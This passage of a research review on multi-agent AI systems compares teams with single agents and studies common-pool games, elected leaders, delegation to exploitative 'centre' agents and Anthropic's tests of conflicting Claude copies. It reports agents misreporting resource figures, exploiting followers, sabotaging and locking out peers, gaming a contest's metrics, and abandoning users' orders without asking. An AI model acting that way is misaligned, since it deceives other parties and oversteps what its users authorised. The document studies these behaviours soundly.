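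Yang and Shi also gave a single agent the same routine of planning and reviewing. It did about as well as the ordinary single agent and beat the team in both of these cases, so the team's worse results came from dividing the work or from hiding the tools. The team also didn't make significantly fewer wrongful changes to the records, though its policy adviser had no veto. Two low-scoring cases and one flawed team can't refute the rule in general, but they are a good reason not to rely on it in customer service.

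### Other comparisons from 2026

Most other recent studies also report poor results for teams. Lin (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, found that at most one of six team designs beat a comparable single agent. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, found that automatically designed teams cost up to ten times as much as one model answering several times and taking the most common answer, and did worse. Teams designed by experts did better than the automatically designed ones.

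Results with current models are more mixed. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on building software, each at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams with a lead agent cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and only one of the four differences in score was statistically significant.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) describes when communication between agents can help. If all the agents have the same information, talking can't add any, although it may help them think. Communication can help more when agents know different things, when they can use an outside check such as a software test to tell good changes from bad ones, or when different models make different mistakes.

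Even then, the agents have to share what they know. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, five agents chose among four candidates. The facts they all saw favoured the wrong candidate, and those pointing to the right one were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 92.5 per cent of the time, but the debating agents did so 18.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. In 94 per cent of cases, at least one agent left out some of its private facts. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and old, and Gao's much newer agents combined scattered facts far better when they explained their estimates.

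*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for teams without a leader. The agents had no set roles and shared their findings in a common folder. On a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team solved the same number as four times as many agents working separately. In another task, four agents wrote a 1,957-byte program that recognises handwritten digits, while the best single agent needed 3,160 bytes and the best known human solution 2,461. These gains required plenty of computing time and a clear measure of progress. When a program can measure the size and accuracy of every attempt, the agents don't need a supervisor to pick the best.

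### Designing a team without a dominant agent

Kim and colleagues' results give little reason to add a supervisor just for performance. Decentralised teams did better than centralised ones on four of the six benchmarks. In financial analysis, where supervisors helped most, centralised teams scored 63.1 per cent and decentralised teams 60.9. Some of these gaps could be due to chance. Splitting a task that one agent could have done alone usually lowered performance more than choosing the worse of the two team structures.

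A designer can avoid much of that loss by dividing permissions while leaving the work whole. For example, one purchasing agent could handle an order from start to finish, while a second agent or ordinary code must approve the payment. This would need far fewer messages than a debate over every step, and the approver would check the payment without running the team. Kim and colleagues didn't test this design, because their arrangements changed who did the work and who had the final say at the same time.

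Teams of peers may also be easier to diversify, which matters for avoiding correlated failures. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in web research, decentralised teams scored on average 2 percentage points higher than teams of only the stronger model, while centralised teams scored 12.6 points lower. Among the centralised mixtures, a weak supervisor with strong subagents did slightly better than a strong supervisor with weak subagents. The agent with the final say therefore needn't be the most capable, although a weak supervisor may be easier to mislead.

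Large groups of peers are likely to need many turns per task. Kim and colleagues' formula predicts about 69 for six agents and 157 for ten, though they fitted it to averages from small teams.

The study measures the drawbacks of distributing control better than the benefits. No agent was hostile or self-interested, and Kim and colleagues didn't disable a supervisor to see whether peers would cope better. They also gave all the agents on a team the same goal. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues gave each agent its own user to serve, and the group did worse in all four test environments than when one agent served all the users. Naming a leader and setting clear priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. Group food orders went better under a rule that stopped any agent from ordering until it had read its messages.

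## A shared resource with and without a dominant agent

A shared budget is a *common-pool resource*, a stock that all users can draw on and that overuse destroys. Fisheries and underground water are the classic examples, and agents that share computing time have a similar problem. Each user keeps everything it takes but bears only part of the loss. The ecologist Garrett Hardin called the result the "tragedy of the commons" in 1968, and many scholars and officials concluded that someone from outside had to impose rules on the users.

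### Rules that users make themselves

The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that users of a shared resource can often make the rules for it themselves. She and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies of fisheries, irrigation systems and other shared resources. Of the 25 farmer-run irrigation systems they compared, 18 performed well, a higher proportion than among the government-run systems. The self-organised groups all had rules about who could use the resource and how much they could take, and they watched for and punished rule-breakers.

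Ostrom found no specific rule that worked everywhere, so she looked for broader "design principles" that long-lived systems had in common. Several of them concern power:

- Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
- The people who monitor use are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start very low and rise if someone keeps breaking the rules.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply nearby.
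- The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.

These principles leave room for leaders, as long as the users can check them. Ostrom also didn't think smaller was always better. In her studies of American cities, no large centralised police department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods, but cities benefited from having only a few crime laboratories and radio services. She called such arrangements *polycentric*, meaning they have several independent centres of decision.

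### Human bosses and kings

In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) tested what happens when one user has more power than the others. They put students in groups of four and gave some groups a common pool of $120. Each student could take up to $30, in steps of $3. Every $3 taken was worth only $1 to the taker, and the four students split the rest of the pool equally. Taking $3 therefore gained a student 25 cents ($1 minus 75 cents of their own share) but cost the group $2. A group earned $120 if nobody took anything and $40 if everyone took the maximum.

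In the basic game, all four students chose at the same time. In a second version, one student was a "boss" who moved last, after seeing what the three "workers" had taken. The boss had the same $30 limit as the workers. In a third version, a "king" also moved last but could take everything the three "peasants" had left. Each group played only once, so nobody could retaliate or build up trust.

Groups with a boss earned about as much as groups of equals (p = 0.71), but with only eight groups with a boss and nine groups of equals, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of moving last. Groups with a king earned significantly less than either. The peasants in those groups also took more than students in groups of equals did, so some of the harm from the king's power occurred before he used it.

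### Twelve rounds with language models

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, the first simulation in which language models share a common-pool resource. All its agents had equal power. Even the best model sustained the resource in less than 54 per cent of runs, and communication between the agents was essential to sustaining it.

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent more power. Borah's simulation, SovSim, turns Cox and colleagues' game into one of 12 rounds, played by four copies of the same model. The pool starts at $120. After each round, whatever is left doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but if less than $12 is left the pool is gone for good. In each round, agent $i$ earns

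$$\pi_i = \frac{z_i}{3} + \frac{R}{4},$$

where $z_i$ is the amount it takes and $R$ is what remains after everyone has taken their share. SovSim has the same boss and king as the human experiment, plus a version in which the king also controls information. There, only the king sees the size of the pool. It announces a figure to the peasants, who know that the figure may be false.

Suppose all four agents take $15 each. That leaves $60, so each agent earns $5 plus $15, or $20, and the pool doubles back to $120. Now suppose the three peasants take $15 each and the king takes the remaining $75. The king earns $25, each peasant earns $5, and the pool is gone. The king gains an extra $5 once but gives up $20 in every later round. Even a completely selfish king should therefore wait until the last round before taking everything.

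GPT-4o's kings did roughly this, taking about $15 in each of the first 11 rounds and about $75 in the twelfth. One explained that in the final month there was "no need to consider sustainability". Most other models did much worse. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King that can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
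| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with groups of equals, survival rates fell by an average of 53 per cent with a boss, 77 per cent with a king and 87 per cent with a king that could misreport. Borah also tested five models from other companies. All five always sustained the pool in groups of equals. Four always did so with a boss, but only Gemini 3.1 Flash always did so with a king.

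An inability to foresee the long-term effects of what they take doesn't explain the behaviour of SovSim's kings very well, although *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes it as one explanation for agents' failures in GovSim. GPT-4o mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 of Borah's test questions, yet its kings took 96 per cent of what the peasants had left and destroyed the pool almost immediately. The word "king" doesn't seem to be the cause either, since the results barely changed when Borah replaced the titles with neutral names for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

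### How far to trust the result

Across all eleven models, the pool tended to run out sooner when the leader took a larger share of what remained (a correlation of −0.86). This partly follows from the rules of the game, so it is weaker evidence that leaders determine the outcome than the figure suggests. A king that takes everything in the first round ends the game at once, whatever the peasants do.

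The sample is also small. Borah ran each model five times per condition, at a setting that makes its answers nearly deterministic, and several models produced the same result every time. For those models, five runs are little more informative than one. Every group was four copies of one model, so the experiment didn't test how a restrained model fares alongside a greedy one. All the models are now well behind the best available, and stronger models might more easily infer that a king gains by waiting.

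Borah's comparison with human players seems to rest on a misreading. Borah reports that human kings took $18.16 after the peasants had left $13.41 in the pool, which is impossible. The $13.41 is what each peasant left of a possible $30, so the king could take up to about $70. Cox and colleagues seem to measure the king's choice from the same $30 baseline, so human kings would have taken about $48. GPT-4o's kings, which took $17.40 in the first round, would then be much more restrained than people rather than almost identical to them. But the human kings played only once and had no future pool to protect, so neither comparison is strong evidence about character.

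SovSim also leaves out nearly everything that Ostrom thought made self-government work. The agents can't talk to each other, punish anyone or change the rules. Borah likens the boss's $30 limit to Ostrom's graduated penalties, but a limit makes overuse impossible, whereas a penalty makes it costly. SovSim therefore shows what a dominant agent does when nobody can respond except by taking more or less. (*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets the agents in a GovSim commons govern themselves.)

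### Electing a leader

Leaders did much better in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026). The agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month, the remaining fish multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3, and a run lasts at most six months. Most groups had eight agents. In groups with elections, four agents were candidates, instructed to play characters ranging from altruistic to competitive.

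Every month, the candidates publish plans, the other agents vote, and the candidate with the most votes becomes leader. All the agents then fish in private. Only the leader sees the true catches, which it reports to the group before everyone discusses what to do next. The leader has no right to a larger catch and can't enforce the quotas in its plan.

Faulkner and colleagues report that groups with elected leaders caught 55.4 per cent more fish than groups without leaders and survived 128.6 per cent longer. The averages in their results tables imply smaller gains: about 43 per cent for the catch and 58 per cent for survival (4.7 months instead of 3.0). The benefit depended heavily on the model. With honest instructions, GPT-4o groups survived 4.5 months with elected leaders and 1.9 without, while Gemini 2.5 Flash groups survived almost the full six months either way.

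The Gemini groups still gained from having a leader. They caught 213 tons of fish with one and 114 tons without, evidently because they were too cautious on their own. This suggests that the leader mainly contributed coordination, since with a quota each agent knows how much it can safely take. Timing may also have mattered, because the leader's plan arrives before the first catch and the discussion comes after it. In groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents without a leader, the lake was empty after the first month in every run, before the agents had discussed anything. A fixed quota written into every agent's instructions might have saved those groups just as well, but Faulkner and colleagues didn't test this.

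Elections kept bad leaders out. Voters strongly preferred candidates who cared about the group, and competitive candidates often got no votes at all. When Faulkner and colleagues instead appointed a competitive leader permanently, the lake rarely lasted beyond the first month. A permanent leader who cared about both itself and the group did better than elected leaders, with an average survival of 5.5 months. This comparison is a little unfair to elections, because the groups that held them also contained the selfish candidates who had lost, who kept fishing. Elections are therefore most useful when nobody knows in advance which agent will make a good leader.

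Faulkner and colleagues did not test whether elections could restrain a leader with a king's powers, because their leaders had nothing to seize. The leaders' most important privilege was information, and some abused it. In one run whose instructions permitted deception, a competitive leader falsely reported that 56 tons of fish remained after the group had tried to take 144 tons from a lake that held 100.

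When agents were permitted to deceive, eight-agent GPT-4.1 groups with elected leaders survived 3.3 months instead of 5.4, but the permission made almost no difference to groups without leaders. Every agent had this permission, so the harm may have come from the losing candidates rather than from the leaders' reports. The agents also could not leave a leader they distrusted, and being able to leave can discipline a leader without a vote.

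### Which power did the damage

Moving last did limited damage to the pool by itself. Among Borah's six main models, the pool lasted 3.2 fewer rounds with a boss than with equals, but GPT-4o, GPT-5 and four of the five additional models lost no rounds. Moving last also gave the boss a larger share. GPT-5's bosses took about $30 a round and their workers about $9, which left $63 in the pool and let it recover. At those amounts, a boss earns $25.75 a round and a worker earns $18.75.

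Removing the limit on what the leader could take did much more harm. In the six main models, the pool lasted 8.2 rounds on average with a boss and 4.5 with a king. With a $30 limit, the pool still recovers if two agents take the maximum in every round and the other two take nothing. By the measure that Chen and colleagues applied to coding assistants, removing the limit reduces the smallest group able to destroy the pool from three agents to one, because a king can do it alone.

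The pool can also collapse when the leader takes less but the other agents take more. GPT-5's kings took about $26 in the first round, less than its bosses took, but its peasants took nearly $16 each, whereas the workers had taken about $9 to make room for the boss. The king and peasants together took about $73, more than the pool could replace. In their written reasoning, GPT-5's peasants often argued that holding back was pointless when the king could take the rest. Cox and colleagues' human peasants may have thought the same. A limit on the leader therefore also gives the other agents a reason to hold back.

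Control of information is the hardest to judge. Kings that could misreport the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds, though their instructions told them the figure didn't need to be true. Most understated it so that the peasants would take less and leave more for the king. The kings' average share of the remaining pool rose from 56 to 65 per cent, but the pool lasted only 0.7 fewer rounds, which could be chance. Borah concludes that misreporting redistributes the pool without destroying it sooner.

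That conclusion may be too reassuring. Four of the six models had never sustained the pool even with an honest king, so misreporting could hardly make their results worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash, which Borah left out of this analysis, went from surviving every run to surviving none when its king could misreport. Ordinary code can easily remove both powers by capping what any agent draws from a shared budget in a day and showing every agent the true balance, so that nobody has to rely on the leader's figure.

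## Leaders whose followers can leave

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) studies followers who can leave a leader but can't vote one out, the reverse of the situation Faulkner and colleagues studied. In the model, an agent can work alone or hand its decisions to another agent, the *centre* of a group. Joining saves money because the group shares a fixed cost, but the centre can exploit its followers, who can respond only by leaving.

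Suppose 30 small companies each have a purchasing agent that needs a supplier database costing €12 a day. A group needs only one subscription, so its members split the €12 equally. The centre places everyone's orders, which costs each follower €8 a day because these orders suit its company less well than its own would. The centre can also steer a follower's orders to a supplier that pays commission, earning the centre €2 a day at the follower's expense (an "agency loss" in the terms used for Project Vend). Each evening, the whole arrangement has a 10 per cent chance of ending for good. These numbers are invented, but the formulas that follow come from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues.

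### The smallest group worth joining

Call the fixed cost $\kappa$, the loss of control $\ell$ and the size of the group, including the centre, $m$. An agent on its own pays $\kappa$, and a follower whose centre is honest pays $\kappa/m + \ell$. Joining is worthwhile if the follower pays no more than it would alone, which means

$$m \geq \frac{\kappa}{\kappa - \ell}.$$

Here that is $12/4 = 3$. A follower pays €14 in a group of two and €12 in a group of three, where it just breaks even. Each additional member lowers each follower's bill, down to €8.40 in a group of 30. If all centres were honest, the cheapest arrangement would be a single centre for everyone.

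### The largest group that restrains its centre

When a follower leaves, the centre's share of the subscription rises from $\kappa/m$ to $\kappa/(m-1)$, an increase of $\kappa/(m(m-1))$. Its share rises from €4 to €6 in a group of three, but only from 40 cents to 41 in a group of 30. Large groups are therefore attractive to join but bad at restraining their centre, because each departure costs it so little.

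Followers sign contracts for $L$ days and can leave only when the contract ends. If the arrangement continues from one day to the next with probability $\delta$, a centre that exploits one follower from the first day can expect to gain

$$d + \delta d + \dots + \delta^{L-1}d = d\,\frac{1-\delta^L}{1-\delta},$$

where $d$ is the daily gain. The follower then leaves with probability $\alpha$, and the centre pays more on every later day. Its expected loss is

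$$\alpha\,\frac{\delta^L}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\kappa}{m(m-1)}.$$

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call a group *accountable* if this loss is at least as large as the gain, which is true when

$$m(m-1) \leq \frac{\alpha\kappa\delta^L}{d(1-\delta^L)}.$$

Suppose exploited followers leave 80 per cent of the time. With one-day contracts, the right-hand side is 43.2. A group of seven qualifies, because $7 \times 6 = 42$, but a group of eight doesn't. The table compares the centre's expected loss with the €2 it gains by exploiting one follower for a day.

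| Group size | Daily cost to an honest centre's follower | Rise in centre's daily cost if one follower leaves | Centre's expected total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | €12.00 | €2.00 | €14.40 |
| 7 | €9.71 | €0.29 | €2.06 |
| 8 | €9.50 | €0.21 | €1.54 |
| 30 | €8.40 | €0.01 | €0.10 |

The limit still applies when the centre exploits several followers at once. Its gain rises in proportion to the number of victims, but it loses more from each departure than from the one before, because the group is already smaller.

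Groups of three to seven agents are therefore worth joining and accountable. Dividing thirty agents into groups of this size gives between five and ten groups.

Longer contracts shrink this range quickly. A five-day contract raises the centre's expected gain from €2 to €8.19 and postpones the loss, which may never come if the arrangement ends first. The right-hand side falls to 6.9, so only groups of three qualify, and the 30 agents need exactly ten centres. Each centre then saves €8 a day, and its followers save nothing. With ten-day contracts, the right-hand side is 2.6 and only a group of two would be accountable, but nobody would join one because the follower would pay €14.

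The formulas show which groups could work but don't predict which ones agents will form. A follower in a group of seven could save 21 cents a day by becoming the eighth member of another group. That move would expose all the followers in the larger group to a €2 loss, so agents looking for the lowest bill can remove the accountability that protects them.

### Thirty agents in groups that grow and break up

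Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then had 30 language-model agents play the game. All ran on GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper of two models OpenAI released together in September 2026. The fixed cost was 1 per round, the loss of control 0.6 and the gain from exploiting a follower 0.4. Groups stayed fixed for periods of five rounds, and the game continued after each round with probability 0.99. Exploited followers always had to leave at the end of the period. With these values, the formulas again give groups of three to seven.

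Between periods, the exploited followers left first. Centres then decided whether to carry on, and their remaining followers decided whether to stay. Agents without a group could volunteer to lead, and the program picked one volunteer at random as a new centre. The others joined a centre or worked alone. An agent that had left a centre could not rejoin it immediately, but before each later choice the agent had a 50 per cent chance of regaining that option.

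The researchers ran five matched pairs of 20-period simulations. In one run of each pair, a randomly chosen centre began in charge of all the other agents. In the other, every agent began on its own, then one volunteer became a centre and the rest could choose whether to join it. Each run therefore had at most one centre in the first period, and the two differed mainly in whether the followers had a choice.

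Mukhopadhyay and colleagues counted a period as polycentric if it had at least two groups of three to seven agents.

| Result | Started as one group | Started alone |
|---|---|---|
| Polycentric periods | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Agents' time spent in groups of 3–7 | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Followers' time spent being exploited, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the total gains from joining | 104.4% | 91.9% |

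Every run was polycentric for between 8 and 15 of its 20 periods, and one stayed polycentric for ten periods in a row, but none became stable. Low fees drew agents into large groups, some with up to 14 members. The centres exploited their members, who then left, and new groups formed around old or new centres.

"Polycentric" is defined loosely here. Two groups of three would qualify even if the other 24 agents worked alone, and the centres didn't have to be honest. Agents spent less than 30 per cent of their time in groups of the right size. The rules also slowed the spread of power. Only one new centre could appear at a time, so a single group of 30 needed at least four changes of period to become five groups, although Luna volunteered to lead in 97 per cent of the cases where it could.

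If a centre's share of the gains is above 100 per cent, its followers as a group did worse than if they had all worked alone. This happened in four of the five runs that started as one group, whereas followers did slightly better than working alone in all five runs that started with independent agents. Part of the centres' share came from keeping control of their own decisions rather than from exploitation. Even an honest centre gets 83 per cent of the gains in a group of three and 36 per cent in a group of seven.

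### Does the stronger model exploit more?

The other model released in September, GPT-6 Sol, is more capable than Luna. It costs twenty times as much per token, according to prices in Franzen (2026), *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues showed Sol the decisions that Luna had faced, with the same history and options, and asked what it would do. Sol volunteered to lead in 99 per cent of 4,551 cases, about as often as Luna. But in 1,988 decisions by centres, Sol chose to exploit at least one new follower 41.8 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent for Luna.

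Group size affected exploitation roughly as the model predicts. In groups of three to seven, Sol exploited in 31 per cent of cases and Luna in 21 per cent. In larger groups, the rates were 44 and 28 per cent. Luna's overall rate is higher than both of its rates here, so it must have exploited most often in groups of two. A follower in a group of two is worse off than it would be alone and will probably leave anyway, so the centre loses little by exploiting it.

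The comparison probably overstates the difference between the models, because Sol's answers had no effect on the simulation. If Luna spared its followers in the first round of a period, they were still available in the second, and Sol could choose to exploit them again. Had Sol been in charge, it would have exploited them in the first round and had fewer left to target. The data therefore count the same restraint by Luna several times. In the first round, where this can't happen, the two models exploited at similar rates. When Luna did exploit, it targeted 82 per cent of the available followers, compared with Sol's 74 per cent.

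The models' written explanations differ more clearly. In the 440 cases where only Sol exploited, Luna mostly wrote about the higher fees it would pay after losing followers, while Sol mostly wrote that other agents would soon replace any followers who left. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations may not reveal what caused the decisions. But Sol's argument fits the simulation better than Luna's, because groups often did recover their members.

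These results don't show that either model is inclined to exploit people, because the instructions told each agent to maximise its own payoff, called exploitation an "alternative treatment" and listed it among the permitted actions.

### When centres can replace followers

Accountability depends heavily on the formulas' assumption that nobody ever replaces a follower who leaves. In the purchasing example with one-day contracts, if a centre can fill any vacancy after one day, exploiting a follower in a group of three still earns €2, but the expected loss falls from €14.40 to €1.44. Even the smallest group worth joining is no longer accountable. This may be why exploitation was so common in the simulations, even though its victims always left.

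The formulas also assume that only the victim leaves. Suppose instead that the followers stand together, so that any exploitation gives an 80 per cent chance that all of them leave for good. The centre might then as well exploit everyone, but it would also lose everyone. Comparing the gain and loss as before, the condition changes from a limit on $m(m-1)$ to a limit on $m$:

$$m \leq \frac{\alpha\kappa\delta^L}{d(1-\delta^L)}.$$

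With one-day contracts, the largest accountable group grows from seven to 43, so a single centre could safely serve all 30 agents. With five-day contracts, the limit rises from three to six. With ten-day contracts, there is still no group that is both accountable and worth joining. Followers who can act together therefore don't need several centres to restrain a leader, if they can leave soon enough.

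Followers can act together only if they know what the centre has done to others. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues mention an experiment with Chilean fishers, who often formed one group containing everyone when monitoring was cheap, but formed many smaller groups without monitoring. In the simulations, an exploited follower knew only about its own treatment and couldn't warn anyone. Agents could see the size of every group, but they knew how a centre behaved only if they had belonged to its group. A public record of how each centre treats its followers could make it harder for exploitative centres to replace followers who leave.

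### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a failing organisation can leave, which he called *exit*, or stay and press for change, which he called *voice*. The threat of exit can make a complaint more effective, but members who can leave easily may not bother to complain.

In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa criticises the conclusion that power comes only from being able to leave easily. He argues that people have more reason to organise and speak up when leaving is difficult. Lock-in may therefore not always weaken followers. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' model, followers have no voice, so a longer contract can only weaken them. But members of a real organisation who expect to stay for years may put more effort into holding its leaders to account, provided they have some means of doing so, such as a vote or an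 appeal to an outside authority.

A follower also needs a better option before it has reason to leave. In the purchasing example, an exploited follower in a group of seven pays €11.71 a day, which is less than the €12 it would pay alone. In a single group of 30, it would pay only €10.40. A sensible agent would put up with the exploitation unless another centre offered better terms. The 80 per cent chance of leaving therefore depends on whether rival centres exist.

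Those rivals must also behave differently from one another. If ten centres run on the same model and exploit their followers in the same circumstances, a follower gains little by switching. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues distinguish having several centres (structural polycentricity) from having centres that behave differently (behavioural diversity). Their comparison of Sol and Luna shows that different models can behave differently, but it doesn't test how similarly centres behave when they run on the same model.

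### Many governments in one city

Political scientists had a similar argument about cities. Reformers in the United States complained that large urban areas had too many overlapping local governments and proposed merging them. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, replied that such a polycentric system could work. (Vincent Ostrom was the husband of Elinor Ostrom, whose work on commons came up earlier.) They expected a single large government, which they nicknamed "Gargantua", to suit harbours and airports but to be slow and clumsy with a pavement or a local road junction.

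Residents of a polycentric area can move to a community whose services and taxes they prefer, which puts pressure on the other communities. Ostrom and colleagues thought this competition needed several governments close together and public information about how each one performed. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' agents had plenty of centres nearby but very little information about their performance.

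Under the Lakewood Plan, which began in 1954, small cities in Los Angeles County could also share the savings of a large police force while keeping their own governments. The cities bought services from the county or other suppliers, and each decided how much to buy. The county sold policing in units of one patrol car on continuous duty, with its supporting services. The 30 companies could likewise buy one database subscription together, for 40 cents each, and still place their own orders. The dilemma in the model arises because an agent must give up its decisions to share the cost.

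The city of Los Angeles had earlier done the opposite with water. It built an aqueduct and made neighbouring areas give up their separate governments and join the city if they wanted access to the supply. Opposition grew until further water projects needed the consent of the communities involved, and a group of cities later created a joint water district to bring water from the Colorado River.

Exit can't settle disputes between groups, even when followers have good alternatives. If two purchasing groups wanted the last pallet of paper, their followers' freedom to change groups wouldn't determine who got it. Similarly, a city that pays to clean up its air bears the whole cost while its neighbours share the benefit. Ostrom and colleagues therefore argued that a polycentric system needs ways to resolve conflicts, such as the California courts that divided up underground water. Ostrom (1972)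 admitted in *Polycentricity* that the original article had seriously neglected the general rules within which independent centres operate. Such disputes don't arise in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' model because its groups affect each other only by competing for members.

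## Agents of equal standing: conflict, imitation and collusion

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a dispute of this kind with nobody to settle it. Three copies of the same Claude model each received an order to rewrite a server program in a different programming language, and had four hours to do it. They all worked on the same copy of the program, with equal rights on the machine that ran it, and at first none of them knew that the others existed.

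The agents soon found that something kept undoing their work. With every model Anthropic tried, they assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other while protecting their own versions.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model. Some ended by force, when one agent locked the others out, and some by withdrawal, when all but one gave up. Others ended in a truce that all three agents accepted, and the rest were never settled. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, while 98 per cent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents cleaned up their sabotage, left written apologies and asked a human to decide.

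The 98 per cent figure describes only how the episodes ended. In some of them, one Mythos 5 agent had locked the others out before letting them back in. Anthropic points out that a more capable model can also take forceful action sooner. All three agents were always copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't show how Mythos 5 would fare against an agent that never offers a truce.

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents invented a contest to decide who would own the program. They compared the performance of the versions in the three languages, and the losers handed over the program. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". Whoever chose the test held much of the power, as does the Contract Net manager who sets the threshold for a satisfactory bid.

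A contest is much better than sabotage, but the losing agents abandoned their users' orders without asking the users. The decision wasn't the agents' to make, and calling in a human returned it to the people who had the authority.

Any of the three agents could replace the program or shut out the others on its own, so equal rights didn't divide control here either. Chen and colleagues call this replication. If a rule the agents couldn't change had required two of them to approve any new version, they would have deadlocked almost immediately, because no two wanted the same language. That would have been a good time to ask a human.

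### Swarms with and without a chief executive

Anthropic also tried larger groups whose members shared a goal. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. One set of instructions told the agents to form teams, another specified which teams to form, and a third named one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

This made little difference, and all the games were bad. The chief executive may have had authority without much control, since Anthropic mentions no special permissions for it.

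The choice of model mattered more. In swarms of 80, Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 changes to the shared code, but few were accepted, often because they conflicted with each other. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 did real work on shared files and still had a high acceptance rate.

Searching for security flaws suits a swarm better, because one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents identical instructions, a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search. The agents reviewed each other's findings, but a separate arbiter agent made the final decision about which were new and valid.

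With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million. Independent agents, each assigned its own piece of code to search, found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. But roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were in parts of the projects that the independent agents had not been assigned to search. Within the parts they had been assigned, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable for their cost. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so a company that could afford both would benefit from using both. The swarm's advantage was that its agents could decide where to search, build their own tools and specialise.

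### Many agents making one choice

Agents that share a model and similar instructions often make the same choices. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

Identical choices do more harm when agents share something scarce. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. Many made the same choice to use a program that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. The choice made some sense for each agent alone, as overfishing does for each fisher. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on a procedure, though a request limit in ordinary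 code would not depend on their agreement.

Communication doesn't always help agents cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, agents that could talk to each other still arrived at the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time.

Discussion can also lead a group away from a correct answer. Anthropic ran a test like Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's, dividing the decisive facts among the agents, but used four agents and two options. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

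### What five votes are worth

Correlated failure removes much of the benefit of voting, and a small calculation shows how much. Suppose five agents vote on whether an invoice is genuine, and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong when three, four or all five of them are, which happens with probability

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058.$$

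If five agents each err 20 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 5.8 per cent. But if the agents always err together, the rate stays at 20 per cent, and five votes are no more accurate than one.

Real agents fall somewhere between independent and identical. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of stock-market predictions by language models, describes a simple model in which the voters' shared accuracy varies between questions. It found a correlation of 0.96, where 0 means independent voters and 1 means identical ones. A majority vote of three was right 59.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 64.9 per cent expected from independent voters.

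Using different models should lower the correlation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation $\phi$ between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that $k$ voters are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi},$$

which gives 2.2 for the nine models. However many voters join, the number can't exceed $1/\phi$, or about 2.6. With the same correlation and the model from *Unanimously Bullish*, the five invoice checkers would produce a wrong majority about 16.5 per cent of the time, much closer to 20 than to 5.8.

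On Kohli's main test, the majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0 per cent of the time, whereas independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. The best single model scored 71.8 per cent, and on two other sets of questions the best single model beat the panel, though identifying that model requires checking the answers first. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagree and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators.

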